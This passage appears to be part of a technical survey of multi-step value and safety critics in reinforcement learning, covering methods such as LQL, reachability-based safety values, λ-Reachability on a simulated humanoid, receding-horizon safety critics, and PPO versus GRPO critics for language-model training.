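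*Chunk-Guided Q-Learning* keeps a one-step critic and lets the agent choose every action separately. It also trains a second critic on blocks of actions and pulls the one-step estimates towards the block estimates, more strongly when the block estimate is higher. The pull is asymmetric because committing to a block can't earn more on average than being free to react. For costs, the same reasoning would mean a stronger pull towards lower estimates of danger, which a designer would have to use carefully because cost critics already tend to underestimate danger.

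### Using recorded stretches as limits

Abraham and colleagues keep the one-step target and use longer stretches only to detect estimates that can't be right. Their method, Long-Horizon Q-Learning (LQL), relies on the fact that acting as well as possible from now on is at least as good as following some recorded actions first and acting well afterwards. If $Q^*$ is the highest expected total reward the agent can achieve, then for any later step $j$,

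$$Q^*(s_i,a_i) \ge \mathbb{E}\left[r_i + \dots + \gamma^{j-i-1}r_{j-1} + \gamma^{j-i}\max_a Q^*(s_j,a)\right].$$

Suppose an agent received a reward of $-1$ at each of three steps and then reached a state with an estimate of $-10$. Without discounting, a total of $-13$ is therefore possible. If the estimate for the first state and action is $-20$, LQL pushes it up. If it is $-8$, LQL leaves it unchanged because the recorded actions may have been poor, whereas an ordinary n-step target would pull it down to $-13$.

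LQL's second penalty works in the opposite direction, lowering a later estimate when the observed rewards plus that estimate exceed the estimate for the best action at an earlier state. The penalties reuse calculations that one-step learning already needs, so they slowed training by only about 5% on average.

The hardest test was a maze in which a simulated humanoid had to reach one of five goals, with up to 4,000 steps per episode. The agents trained on 100 million recorded steps with a discount factor of 0.995. The table gives the average success rate over the five goals at the end of training.

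| Method | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| One-step targets | 0.0 |
| 4-step targets | 38.4 |
| 8-step targets | 26.4 |
| 16-step targets | 13.6 |
| 64-step targets | 6.1 |
| LQL with 64-step stretches | 75.7 |

Every reward was either $-1$ or 0, so no total could be positive, but in 14 of 15 one-step runs the average estimate rose above 0 and reached magnitudes of more than 900. This shows that the one-step critics, besides learning slowly, were feeding their own overestimates back into their targets. LQL's estimates stayed within the possible range, but its success rate still varied from 31% to 99% between goals, and on the easiest goal the agent with 4-step targets did equally well.

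The decline with longer targets is consistent with old actions biasing them, but the best length depends on the rest of the method. In Park and colleagues' experiments on the same maze, 50-step targets did far better than one-step targets. Park's agents could relabel past experience with new goals, while Abraham and colleagues trained a separate agent for each goal. The two studies also derived their policies from the critic in different ways. Neither result reliably predicts the best n for another task.

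### What changes when the critic estimates cost

The maze tested reward, and LQL would need several changes to handle costs. The inequality would reverse, because the lowest achievable cost can't be higher than the cost of following the recorded actions and then behaving as safely as possible. A stretch without violations would therefore lower the estimate of danger.

A safe record puts an upper limit on cost only for a critic that estimates the lowest achievable cost, such as one used to judge whether a recovery manoeuvre is still possible. Most cost critics estimate the cost of the current policy, which is also trained to maximise reward. That policy may be more dangerous than the one that produced the record, so its cost may be higher than the recorded cost.

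Random outcomes cause a further problem, because the inequality holds on average but LQL applies it to single records. Suppose a slide across ice has a 10% chance of ending in a crash two steps later. Nine records out of ten contain no crash and would push the estimate down towards 0. The tenth would add no penalty, because a recorded cost above the estimate does not break the inequality. If the one-step target is correctly 0.1 and the penalty has equal weight, the estimate settles where $(q-0.1)^2 + 0.9q^2$ is smallest, at about 0.05, which is half the true risk.

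Abraham and colleagues acknowledge the bias from random outcomes and prove a limit on its size that does not depend on the length of the stretch. They also added random noise to the agents' actions in several tasks, and LQL did at least as well as one-step learning at every noise level. Those tests measured how often agents reached a goal. Halving the estimate of a small risk might barely change that rate, but it could easily put a dangerous action below an alarm threshold.

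A runaway cost critic would also be harder to notice. Negative costs would be the equivalent of the impossible values in the maze, and a designer could prevent the critic from outputting them. But the estimate could still fall to 0, which is a possible value and would make a dangerous state look safe.

### Critics for long answers

Language models are a large-scale example of these trade-offs. They write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and reinforcement learning treats each token as an action. In training on mathematics problems, the only reward usually comes when a program checks the final answer, which can follow thousands of tokens of reasoning.

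With $\lambda = 0.95$ and no discounting, the final reward has a direct weight of $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.006, in the target for a token 100 steps earlier. At 1,000 steps the weight is effectively zero. The rest of the target consists of the critic's estimates, so information about the outcome has to spread back over many updates, as in the corridor. A fully trained critic could still be correct at any distance, but the model keeps changing while the critic is learning.

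Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, investigated why PPO failed on such problems. Soon after training started, the model's answers became much shorter and its accuracy fell. The researchers attributed this to the fading reward and to the common practice of starting the critic as a copy of a reward model. A reward model learns to score finished answers and gives lower scores to unfinished ones, so the critic's estimates rose as an answer got longer. This made early tokens look better than they were, and the model learned to write less.

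Yuan and colleagues first trained the critic with Monte Carlo targets on answers from a fixed version of the model. During the main training, they kept $\lambda = 1$ for the critic but used a smaller $\lambda$ for the policy's advantages to limit noise. They argue that a critic can tolerate noisy targets because it averages over many of them, while noise in the advantages directly disturbs the policy.

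With answers limited to about 8,000 tokens, ordinary PPO solved 5.6% of problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. Pretraining the critic without separate values of $\lambda$ raised this to 29.4%, and the full method reached 41.9%. These results support pretraining more clearly than they support longer critic targets. A run with $\lambda = 1$ for both the critic and the policy also scored 29.4%, with identical results on two other measures, so the two sets of results may come from the same run. In that case, the improvement from 29.4% to 41.9% came from shortening the policy's targets, and no run combined a pretrained critic with a critic $\lambda$ below 1.

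*VAPO* (2025) adopted both changes. It also adjusts $\lambda$ for the policy to the length of the answer, as Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, describe, with

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha H},$$

where $H$ is the number of tokens and $\alpha$ sets how much the method relies on observed outcomes. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the Monte Carlo target keeps a weight of about 0.14 even at the first token of a very long answer. With a fixed $\lambda$ of 0.95, that weight falls below 0.14 once an answer is longer than about 40 tokens.

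Another solution is to do without a critic, so that its errors can't affect the result. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Every token in an answer has the same advantage, so a final failure counts as much for the first token as for the last. According to *S3AC* (2026), such methods are widely used to train reasoning models, partly because critics for long answers are difficult and expensive to train.

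However, GRPO can't isolate the part of an answer that caused the failure, so it needs more samples. Wei and colleagues measured how many in more than 1,200 training runs. In a simple task of swinging up a pendulum, they compared GRPO with a version of PPO that relied heavily on its critic. GRPO needed at least 4 episodes per update to outperform PPO when episodes lasted 5 steps, 256 when they lasted 25 steps, and 65,536 when they lasted 200 steps. Larger batches average out GRPO's noise but do not remove the bias of PPO's critic, so with large enough batches GRPO matches or overtakes a PPO agent that relies too much on its critic.

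They found a similar pattern when training language models to do command-line tasks. PPO beat GRPO by up to 5.9 percentage points with 128 or 512 attempts per update, and the two methods were equal with 2,048. PPO with 128 attempts matched GRPO with 512 while using about a quarter of the computing time. Each of these results comes from a single training run, but they agree with the repeated runs on simpler tasks. The case for a critic is therefore stronger when every attempt is expensive or risky.

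Researchers are still trying to improve such critics. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) argues that part of the difficulty is that a critic normally has to output a number straight away, and found that making such critics larger did not reliably improve their estimates. It proposes a critic that writes out its reasoning before giving an estimate, which led to better estimates and better-trained models.

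GRPO and PPO with $\lambda = 1$ count all rewards up to the end of the episode and nothing after it. If a coding agent's program passes its tests but deletes a customer's files a week later, it gets the same reward as a program that works. A longer target or a better critic can't correct this unless the designer extends the episode or adds a separate estimate of what happens afterwards.

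## Learning the worst future moment over many steps

The multi-step targets described so far add up costs. A sum doesn't quite suit a robot that must never hit anything, because many close passes together shouldn't count as a collision. Some critics therefore estimate the safety value, which is the worst safety signal from a state onwards.

For the car, suppose the signal is minus the distance to the wall in metres, and +1 after a crash. Under full braking from 60 metres at 20 m/s, the car stops with 20 metres to spare, so the safety value is −20. From 41 metres it is −1, and from 39 metres it is +1. A positive value means a violation will happen, and the size of a negative value is the closest the car will get to the wall. An expected sum of costs would be 0 from both 60 and 41 metres.

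*Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2021) compared agents trained on a sum of costs with an agent trained on worst moments. Each controlled a particle that moves steadily upwards and can only steer left or right, and had to reach a box without touching any obstacle. The agents trained on a sum did well only with a suitable crash penalty, and even then often passed close to the obstacles. They failed to steer around two thin obstacles that blocked the way. The agent trained on worst moments got nearly every starting position right. But the sum used a discount factor of 0.95, which leaves a penalty 50 steps away with only 8% of its weight, while the worst-moment objective used 0.9999. This difference may explain part of the gap.

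### Why the updates can settle on a wrong answer

Safety values obey their own version of the Bellman equation, the safety Bellman equation:

$$V(x) = \max\{\ell(x),\, V(x')\}.$$

Here $\ell(x)$ is the safety signal in the present state and $x'$ is the next state. The worst moment from now on is either the present one or the worst moment from the next state on. The equation carries the value of a crash back to earlier states without discounting it, however far away the crash is.

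Errors also pass back to earlier states without shrinking, as they do for summed costs without discounting. If the robot that circles safely forever now has a signal of −1 in every state, the equation holds whenever all the states share the same estimate and that estimate is −1 or more. Repeated updates therefore may not reach the true value of −1.

Only estimates that are too high get stuck this way. If all estimates start below the lowest possible signal, then after $k$ rounds of exact updates each one equals the worst of the first $k$ signals, so it rises towards the true value as $k$ grows. Starting low doesn't reliably prevent the problem with a neural network, because a single estimate that is too high by chance can spread around the whole loop, and no later update will lower it.

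Control engineers have long solved equations of this kind with Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis, which uses a known model of the system to compute the safety value on a grid of states. The grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and Hsu and colleagues say the method is practical only up to about five. In *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019) changed the equation so that reinforcement learning could solve it approximately, and tested this approach on simulated systems with up to 18 state variables.

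### A discount with a blind spot

Their equation is

$$V(x) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(x) + \gamma\max\{\ell(x),\, V(x')\}.$$

As with summed costs, the discount acts like a chance of $1-\gamma$ that the episode ends immediately, so that only the present signal counts. It also gives the equation a single solution. *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticizes this discount as ad hoc. The random ending does give the discount a meaning, but the critic then estimates the average worst signal up to that ending instead of the worst signal ever.

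Suppose the signal is −1 until a violation of +1 that is $d$ steps away. At the violation the value is 1. One step earlier it is $-(1-\gamma)+\gamma = 2\gamma-1$, and repeating the calculation gives

$$V_d = 2\gamma^d - 1.$$

This becomes negative once $\gamma^d$ falls below one half. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a perfectly trained critic therefore rates a state as safe when a violation is certain but 69 or more steps away. The threshold is 7 steps for $\gamma = 0.9$, 693 for 0.999 and 6,932 for 0.9999. More training can't remove this error, because it is part of the equation's solution. Only a larger $\gamma$ raises the threshold.

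The scale of the signal matters as much as $\gamma$. With signals of −1 and +1, the car braking from 39 metres has a value of 0.42, which correctly indicates danger. If the signal is minus the distance in metres, the same car has a value of about −4.0, because the large distances early on outweigh the single +1 at the end. A critic with $\gamma = 0.99$ would then classify a car that is going to crash as safe by a wide margin, and $\gamma$ would have to be about 0.999 for the value to be positive. A designer can reduce this effect by cutting the signal off at −1, so that all distances beyond one metre count the same.

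### A random stretch of observed signals

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, replace the one-step target with one that covers a random number of steps. It resembles the λ-return for sums, but takes a maximum over the observed signals. For each recorded state, the method

1. draws a number of steps $n$, where each further step has probability $\lambda$, so that $n = k$ has probability $(1-\lambda)\lambda^{k-1}$
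2. takes the worst of the next $n$ observed signals, starting with the present one
3. with probability $\delta^n$, also includes the critic's estimate for the state after those $n$ steps, and otherwise ignores that estimate
4. moves the estimate for the recorded state towards the result.

With $\lambda = 0.99$, the stretch is 100 steps long on average. A target directly includes a violation $d$ steps away if $n$ is greater than $d$, which has probability $\lambda^d$. For the car at 39 metres, this probability is 71%, so most targets include the crash after a single recorded accident. With $\lambda = 0.5$, it is less than one in ten billion, so information about the crash has to pass back through many estimates.

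Sometimes ignoring the estimate is what makes the updates converge. Two sets of estimates that differ by at most 1 lead to different targets only when the target uses the estimate. The largest difference therefore shrinks, on average over $n$, by at least the factor

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}(1-\lambda)\lambda^{k-1}\delta^k = \frac{(1-\lambda)\delta}{1-\lambda\delta}.$$

When $\lambda$ and $\delta$ are both 0.99, this is about 0.50. If all states are updated exactly and at the same time, the error falls to 1% of its starting value within 7 rounds, compared with 459 for the discounted one-step equation with $\gamma = 0.99$.

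Ignoring the estimate also creates a blind spot, since a target that stops before the violation and leaves out the estimate contains no sign of danger. Chen and colleagues prove that the converged value is never above the true one. In the example with signals of −1 and +1, the value at distance $d$ works out as $2w_d - 1$, where $w_0 = 1$ and

$$w_d = \delta\,w_{d-1} + (1-\delta)\lambda^d.$$

For $\lambda = \delta = 0.99$ this gives $w_d = 0.99^d(1 + 0.01d)$, which falls below one half at 167 steps. The blind spot remains, but it starts more than twice as far away as with the one-step equation.

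Having two parameters makes the blind spot easier to move. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.99 to 0.999 in the one-step equation makes each round of updates about ten times less effective. Raising $\lambda$ to 0.999 while keeping $\delta$ at 0.99 moves the blind spot out to about 800 steps and also speeds up convergence, by reducing the convergence factor to 0.09. However, this requires much longer stretches of experience from the policy under evaluation.

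Records are finite, so Chen and colleagues limit $n$ to 200 steps or the end of the record. With $\lambda = 0.99$, this cap reduces the average stretch to about 69 steps. They also start the critics at −2, a safer value than any signal the robot normally produces, to keep estimates from getting stuck too high.

For the same reason, they train two critics and use the lower estimate in the target, which is the opposite of the remedy described earlier for cost critics. In a safe state, an estimate that is too high becomes the target, while the observed signal replaces one that is too low, so random errors push the estimates upwards. Taking the lower of two estimates limits this effect. But when a violation is unavoidable and hasn't happened yet, the correct estimate is higher than the signals observed so far, and taking the lower of the two estimates makes the danger look smaller.

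### A humanoid robot in simulation

Chen and colleagues tested the method on a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 37 joints. They trained a walking policy and then left it unchanged. In the first task, the robot walked on flat ground, and a violation meant its body dropped below 20 cm or tilted more than 45 degrees. The second task added slopes and stairs, along with 187 height measurements of the ground. In the third, a 50-gram ball flew at the robot every few seconds from 2 to 5 metres away, and a hit also counted as a violation.

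At the start of each episode, a random disturbance pushed the robot towards danger. The records came from 2,048 copies of the robot running for 1,000 steps each, and each critic trained on them for 2,000 updates. The one-step critic used for comparison followed the equation of Fisac and colleagues, with $\gamma$ rising from 0.9 to 0.99 during training. Another critic used plain supervised learning, where the label for each state was the worst signal in the rest of the recorded episode.

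The table gives two percentages for each task. The first is the critic's warning time as a share of the longest possible warning time, which runs from the start of the episode to the violation. The second is the share of doomed states that the critic classified as safe.

| Critic | Flat ground | Rough ground | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.99 | 99.98 / 0.21 | 97.92 / 6.49 | 99.40 / 6.12 |
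| λ = 0.95 | 99.97 / 0.38 | 96.43 / 9.23 | 98.63 / 9.15 |
| λ = 0.5 | 56.52 / 31.91 | 52.40 / 45.45 | 44.80 / 48.02 |
| λ = 0 | 26.39 / 47.42 | 21.97 / 60.17 | 23.85 / 59.63 |
| Discounted one-step | 22.05 / 49.31 | 21.94 / 59.68 | 22.61 / 60.47 |
| Supervised labels | 99.99 / 0.09 | 99.35 / 2.71 | 99.72 / 2.05 |

A critic that always predicted disaster would get perfect scores on both measures, so Chen and colleagues also measured the mean squared error between the estimates and the worst signals in the records. On flat ground, the error was 0.09 with $\lambda = 0.99$ and 1.04 for the discounted one-step critic, so the long-horizon critic was not just predicting disaster all the time. In the collision task, the errors were much closer, at 0.13 and 0.18, although the one-step critic missed ten times as many doomed states, which shows that an average error can hide a serious weakness near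 the critical moments.

The critics with $\lambda = 0$ and $\lambda = 0.99$ give the cleanest comparison, because they differ only in the length of their targets. Most of the benefit already appeared at $\lambda = 0.95$, where the average stretch was 20 steps, and limiting the stretches to 50 steps barely changed the results with $\lambda = 0.99$. A single target evidently doesn't have to cover a whole fall, as long as a few backups together can.

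Using the critic's estimate less often did more harm. With $\delta = 0.5$, only about 1% of targets would use it, and on flat ground the share of doomed states called safe rose from 0.21% to 17.54%.

### Slow learning or a permanent limit

In Chen and colleagues' experiment, 2,000 one-step updates did not pass information about a distant violation back to earlier states. They conclude that one-step updates cannot do this reliably, which is a broader claim than the experiment shows. Each update used 256 samples, or 512,000 in total, while the records contained about two million states, so most recorded states never served as a starting point for an update.

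The critics' targets also used estimates from a slow-moving copy of the network, which moved 5% of the way towards the current network every ten updates, or 200 times during training. By the corridor formula, the estimate takes about $20d$ such moves to reflect half of a violation $d$ steps away, so this lag alone would stop the information from spreading much further than ten steps.

The results for $\lambda = 0.5$ fit this explanation. The targets cover two steps on average, so information should spread about twice as far as with $\lambda = 0$, and the share of warning time roughly doubled in all three tasks. A one-step critic with far more training might close much of the gap, at least for violations closer than its blind spot. Chen and colleagues trained each critic with a single random seed, but the differences between the longest and shortest horizons are so large and consistent that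 they are unlikely to be due to chance.

The supervised critic did about as well as λ-Reachability on flat ground and missed fewer than half as many doomed states in the other two tasks. A designer who has whole episodes from a fixed policy therefore has little reason to bootstrap. Chen and colleagues reply that a robot in continuous operation has no clear episodes, so labels from incomplete records would be biased. The supervised labels in the experiment benefited from episodes that each began with a disturbance, and Chen and colleagues assumed that a robot still safe at the end would stay safe. The result with 50-step stretches suggests that λ-Reachability could work with much shorter records.

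### The same critics on a real robot

For the hardware tests, Chen and colleagues trained new critics in simulation and applied them to recordings of a real G1 with 29 joints. They pushed the robot in one task and threw balls at it in the other, while a motion-capture system tracked the robot and the ball. The table reports the same two measures as before, both as percentages.

| Critic | Flat ground | Collisions |
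|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.99 | 80.91 / 20.31 | 73.59 / 30.54 |
| λ = 0.95 | 82.24 / 20.31 | 72.09 / 31.83 |
| λ = 0.5 | 84.26 / 18.77 | 48.78 / 48.35 |
| λ = 0 | 74.25 / 31.80 | 41.29 / 53.99 |
| Discounted one-step | 62.07 / 45.21 | 13.52 / 72.20 |
| Supervised labels | 84.42 / 19.92 | 79.63 / 23.21 |

All the long-horizon critics did worse than in simulation. Among the λ-Reachability critics on flat ground, the one with $\lambda = 0.5$ gave the earliest warnings and missed the fewest doomed states. In the collision task, long horizons still had a large advantage.

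Chen and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the sensors. On flat ground, the critic's only inputs are noisy readings from the robot's own body. A critic trained on long stretches of simulation depends on a predictable future, while a short-horizon critic relies more on what is happening now. In the collision task, most of the danger comes from the ball, whose path is smooth and easy to predict. A ball launched as in the simulation takes 0.3 to 1.7 seconds to arrive, or roughly 17 to 83 steps at 50 steps per second, so two-step targets help little.

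The explanation is plausible, but the flat-ground result is weak evidence for it. The lead of $\lambda = 0.5$ is about three percentage points, while the standard deviations are 5 points for $\lambda = 0.99$ and 12 for $\lambda = 0.5$. The supervised critic, whose labels cover the rest of the episode, gave warnings just as early as $\lambda = 0.5$. If long horizons were the main problem, it should have been affected most.

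The comparison with the discounted method is also harder to interpret on hardware than in simulation, because Chen and colleagues added three terms to the training of their own critics, including one that directly rewards getting the sign right. In the collision task, λ-Reachability with $\lambda = 0$ achieved 41% of the possible warning time and the discounted method 14%. Both use one-step targets, so a longer horizon can explain only the further increase from 41% to 74%.

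These critics also trained for 10,000 updates instead of 2,000. The discounted one-step critic did much better on flat ground than it had in simulation, but worse in the collision task. Since the robot, the records and the definition of a fall had also changed, the results do not show how much the extra training helps.

### From judging a policy to improving it

λ-Reachability estimates the danger under a fixed policy. If that policy never learned to step aside, the critic will predict a hit for a ball that a better policy could dodge. Chen and colleagues propose using their targets inside methods that also train the policy, but did not test this.

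Longer targets are harder to use with recorded data because, as with summed costs, they include the results of later mistakes in the data. A one-step target can avoid this by using the lowest estimate among the actions available in the next state, so a method that uses it can learn the best achievable safety value from records of poor behaviour.

*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, a recent paper co-authored by Fisac, keeps the discounted one-step equation and uses it to train a policy. One critic learns the safety value of the current policy, and a second learns a task value capped by that safety value. Once the expected reward exceeds the safety value, further reward adds nothing, so the policy must protect its safety margin to gain more. The safety critic learns on a faster schedule to keep up with the changing policy. In simulated control tasks with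 disturbances, the trained policies had almost no violations. The safe region is exact only as $\gamma$ approaches 1, so the blind spot remains.

### Other ways to a single answer

One alternative is to discount the worst moment itself, without averaging in the present signal:

$$V(x) = \max\{\ell(x),\, \gamma V(x')\}.$$

A violation of +1 at distance $d$ then gives a value of $\gamma^d$, which is positive at any distance. In *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026) prove that this kind of discount gives a unique solution and keeps the correct sign. They criticise earlier discounted versions for changing the meaning of the safety value. In their numerical tests, the boundary between safe and unsafe states was nearly the same as the one from Hamilton-Jacobi analysis.

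The value no longer has the wrong sign, but it is so small that distant danger is still hard to detect. For a danger 300 steps away, with $\gamma = 0.99$, the value is 0.05. A state that stays safe forever has a value of 0, whatever its margin, so a network would have to distinguish 0.05 from 0.

Tabbara, Badr and Sibai (2025), in *Computing Sound and Accurate Upper and Lower Bounds on Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Value*, use the same equation to compute upper and lower bounds on a grid, and split the cells they can't yet classify. They count a state as safe only if its value is strictly on the safe side of 0, but under their equation, no state that stays safe forever can have such a value. This problem doesn't arise over a fixed period, which El-Hajj and colleagues also consider. Over 100 steps, for example, a robot with a constant signal of −1 has a value of −0.37, which is clearly below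 0.

#### Reaching safety in time

A designer can also ask whether the agent will reach a goal without a violation on the way. For the car, the goal could be to stop. Hsu and colleagues add a discount to this "reach-avoid" problem using the same random ending as before, but they count an episode that ends before the agent reaches the goal as a failure.

This changes the direction of the error. If the goal is $d$ steps away and all signals are −1 or +1, the value is $1 - 2\gamma^d$, where negative means success. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the critic predicts success up to 68 steps away and failure beyond that. It correctly predicts success for the car at 41 metres, which needs 40 steps to stop. For the car at 39 metres, it predicts failure whatever the discount factor. At 40 m/s the car would need 80 steps, so the critic would predict failure even if there were plenty of road left to stop. Hsu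 and colleagues prove that the exact solution never predicts success for a state from which success is impossible.

That guarantee doesn't hold for neural networks. Hsu and colleagues measured how often the critic predicted success but the learned policy failed. For a simplified car that had to reach a central area, this false-success rate was 6.6% or 7.9%, depending on how sharply the car could turn. It was 20% for a simulated lunar lander and 23.3% for a pursuit game between two cars. The approach also needs a goal where the agent is known to be safe, which is easy to define for a car that can park but harder for a walking robot.

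*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a related value for safely reaching a known base region. With or without discounting, this value is positive for exactly the states from which the region can be reached safely under the policy. Discounting therefore doesn't give it the wrong sign, but the value again becomes very small when reaching the region takes a long time.

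#### Only safe or unsafe

Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, do without a discount and accept that the equation has many solutions. Their critic gives each state and action a value of 1 if failure is unavoidable afterwards and 0 otherwise:

$$b(s,a) = i(s) + (1-i(s))\min_{a'} b(s',a').$$

Here $i(s)$ is 1 if the present state is a failure and 0 otherwise. They prove that in a deterministic system every solution except one describes a region in which the agent can stay safe forever. The car at 39 metres can't be safe under any exact solution. If it were, some next state would also have to be safe, then the one after that, and so on up to the wall, where $i(s)$ is 1.

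The exception is the solution that gives every state the value 1, meaning unsafe. It satisfies the equation because every state then leads to another state with the value 1. To avoid it, the designer has to supply some examples known to be safe. The algorithm labels recorded steps with the current critic, trains the critic until it fits all the labels, and recomputes them. It repeats this until the critic already fits the recomputed labels.

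Castellano and colleagues tested the method on a pendulum that had to stay above the horizontal, using safe examples from near the upright position. The method failed less often during training than the discounted method of Fisac and colleagues, and its final policy was almost perfectly safe. The discounted method matched that safety only with cautious thresholds that ruled out many safe actions. The discounted method's discount factor was 0.9999 and episodes lasted at most 200 steps, so estimation errors or slow learning probably explain more of the difference than the blind spot.

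A binary critic does not show when the margin is shrinking. Its guarantee requires the equation to hold in every state, but training can check it only on recorded steps. The critic also works poorly in random environments. If every drive has some small chance of a crash, a critic that allows no chance of failure has to classify every state as unsafe.

#### Estimating a probability

Worst-moment critics have the opposite problem with randomness, because they can classify a risky state as safe. If the car has a 10% chance of a crash with signal +1 and otherwise stays at −1, the average worst signal is −0.8. A critic trained towards that average classifies the state as safe, as it would for any crash probability below 50%. The designer could lower the threshold below zero, but the crash probability it corresponded to would depend on the scale of the signal.

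Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, instead estimate a lower bound on the probability of reaching a goal without a violation. The agent minimises a cost such as energy use while keeping that probability above a chosen level. Discounting gives their equation a unique solution, but it also shrinks the bound. A policy that always reaches the goal after exactly 200 steps gets a bound of only 0.13 with $\gamma = 0.99$, so an agent that needs 90% reliability would reject it.

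Pan and colleagues correct for this by dividing the bound by a compensation factor, the average of $\gamma^T$ over successful episodes, where $T$ is the number of steps to the goal. In the example the factor is also 0.13, so the division gives the correct probability of 1. In general the correction is approximate, so the result is no longer a guaranteed lower bound. In simulated robot tasks, their agents met the required probability more consistently than earlier methods did, and at a lower cost.

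## Predicting failure within a window, from records and from simulation

A worst-moment critic has to cover the whole future, but many safety checks only predict whether anything will go wrong within the next $H$ steps. A designer can make that prediction by looking at what followed each state in recorded runs, or by training a model of the environment and simulating those steps.

### Labels from recorded runs

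Siwei Ju, Jan Peters and Oleg Arenz use recorded runs in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*. Each recorded state gets the label $y = 1$ if no failure, such as a fall, occurred in the next $H$ steps, and $y = 0$ otherwise. The critic learns to output a score $p$ between 0 and 1 that matches these labels. For each state, training reduces

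$$-w\left[\,y\log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\right],$$

where $w$ is 1 for safe states and $0.95^n$ for a state with a failure $n$ steps later. A failure 25 steps away therefore counts 0.28 times as much as an immediate one, and a failure 50 steps away 0.08 times as much. The reason for the weighting is that the longer the gap, the less certain it is that the earlier state had anything to do with the failure.

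The labels come straight from the records, so information about a failure doesn't have to spread back through other estimates, but they only cover failures within the window. With $H = 25$, the car braking from 39 metres gets the label "safe" for another nine steps, although failure was unavoidable from the start.

The score is not an ordinary probability, because the weighting lowers it and the sampling raises it. If half the visits to some state end in a failure 25 steps later, the weighting makes the best-fitting risk 22% instead of 50%. Ju and colleagues, like Günster and colleagues, keep failures in a separate memory, and they draw 80% of each training batch from it. Without the weighting, a state with average risk would then get a score of 80%. If a state always leads to failure within the window, its best-fitting risk is 100% despite both effects.

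Two further terms keep the score from changing abruptly between similar states or from one step to the next. In safe stretches, training penalises any step on which the score falls more than halfway to a threshold of 0.5. If the score is 0.9, for example, the next score should be at least 0.7.

Five critics learn separately, and the check uses the average of their two lowest scores. If the scores are 0.9, 0.85, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, the result is 0.5, compared with a mean of 0.71 for all five.

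### The smallest correction

The check applies the same halving rule to every action the robot is about to take. If the last score was 0.9 and the critic gives the proposed action 0.6, the action falls short by 0.1. The method then changes the action as little as possible. It treats the score as a straight-line function of the action near the proposal, with slope $a$, and adds

$$\frac{\text{shortfall}}{\|a\|^2 + \sigma^2/1000}\;a,$$

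where $\sigma$ is the disagreement between the critics. If the slope is 0.5 per unit of motor command, the correction is 0.2 units. The term with $\sigma$ makes almost no difference here. It matters when the action barely affects the score, because the formula would otherwise demand an enormous correction on the strength of an uncertain slope.

This takes one short calculation per step, whereas many safety filters solve an optimisation problem. The straight line is a good approximation only near the proposed action, so large corrections are less reliable. Ju and colleagues therefore also train the policy to propose actions close to the corrected ones, and the filter needs to correct less as training goes on.

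### How long the window should be

They tested the method on a simulated Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. In some tests they added random noise to the robot's actions, and in others they gave it sudden pushes twice as strong as in training. They ran both kinds of test on flat and uneven ground, with disturbances at a range of frequencies.

An ordinary PPO policy with no safety check failed even when action noise was infrequent. A check based on a learned barrier function helped, and the receding-horizon critic did better still, particularly on uneven ground. The results appear only as curves, and there was no test on a real robot.

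Ju and colleagues also varied the window, comparing $H = 1$, 10, 25 and 50 with five training runs each. Every window was better than no check. With $H = 1$, the robot fell more often under strong disturbances because the warning came too late. The best compromise was $H = 25$, or half a second. Doubling the window to one second made the critic harder to train and the robot overcautious. The robot earned less reward and, in some conditions, succeeded less often.

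A simple calculation suggests how a longer window can do this. Suppose random pushes give the robot a 2% chance of falling at each step, whatever its state. The chance of a fall within the window is 18% for $H = 10$, 40% for $H = 25$ and 64% for $H = 50$. With a threshold of 50%, every state looks unsafe at $H = 50$. The filter keeps changing the robot's actions, but no action can help because the push that will knock the robot over hasn't happened yet.

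Old records may add to the problem. Labels for a long window have the same bias as uncorrected multi-step targets, and the memory of failures keeps those labels long after the policy has improved. Ju and colleagues themselves attribute the decline to noisier labels and overfitting to the training conditions, but they did not measure how much each contributed.

They also compared their critic with SafeFall, a fall predictor for humanoid robots whose only training examples of danger come from the last 100 milliseconds before a fall. The table shows the results when the robot was pushed.

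| | Ju and colleagues, flat | SafeFall, flat | Ju and colleagues, uneven | SafeFall, uneven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe episodes rated safe (%) | 8.0 | 16.8 | 17.6 | 24.8 |
| Safe episodes rated unsafe (%) | 7.4 | 1.6 | 6.1 | 1.3 |
| Average warning (steps) | 30 | 12 | 25 | 17 |

The receding-horizon critic missed fewer failures and warned earlier, but raised more than four times as many false alarms. Its warnings came an average of 30 steps before failure, which is longer than the 25-step window, so some came before the training labels indicated a coming failure. Those warnings may reflect a general tendency to warn more than an ability to predict the specific failure. It is also unclear which window produced the warnings, because the text recommends $H = 25$ but the list of settings gives $H = 5$.

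### Simulating what has not happened

Records contain only the actions that somebody took. To predict what would follow from a different action, an agent needs a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and an action. The agent can simulate any number of steps by feeding each predicted state back into the model, a process called a rollout. If the designer has specified which states count as violations, a rollout can predict a crash before any real car has crashed.

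Thomas and colleagues built an early deep-learning method of this kind, called Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization (SMBPO). It repeats four steps:

1. run the current policy for an episode and store what happened
2. train several neural networks to predict the next state and reward from the stored data
3. start from stored states and simulate 10 steps with the current policy, picking one of the networks at random for each step
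4. train the critic and the policy on a mixture of 10% real and 90% simulated steps.

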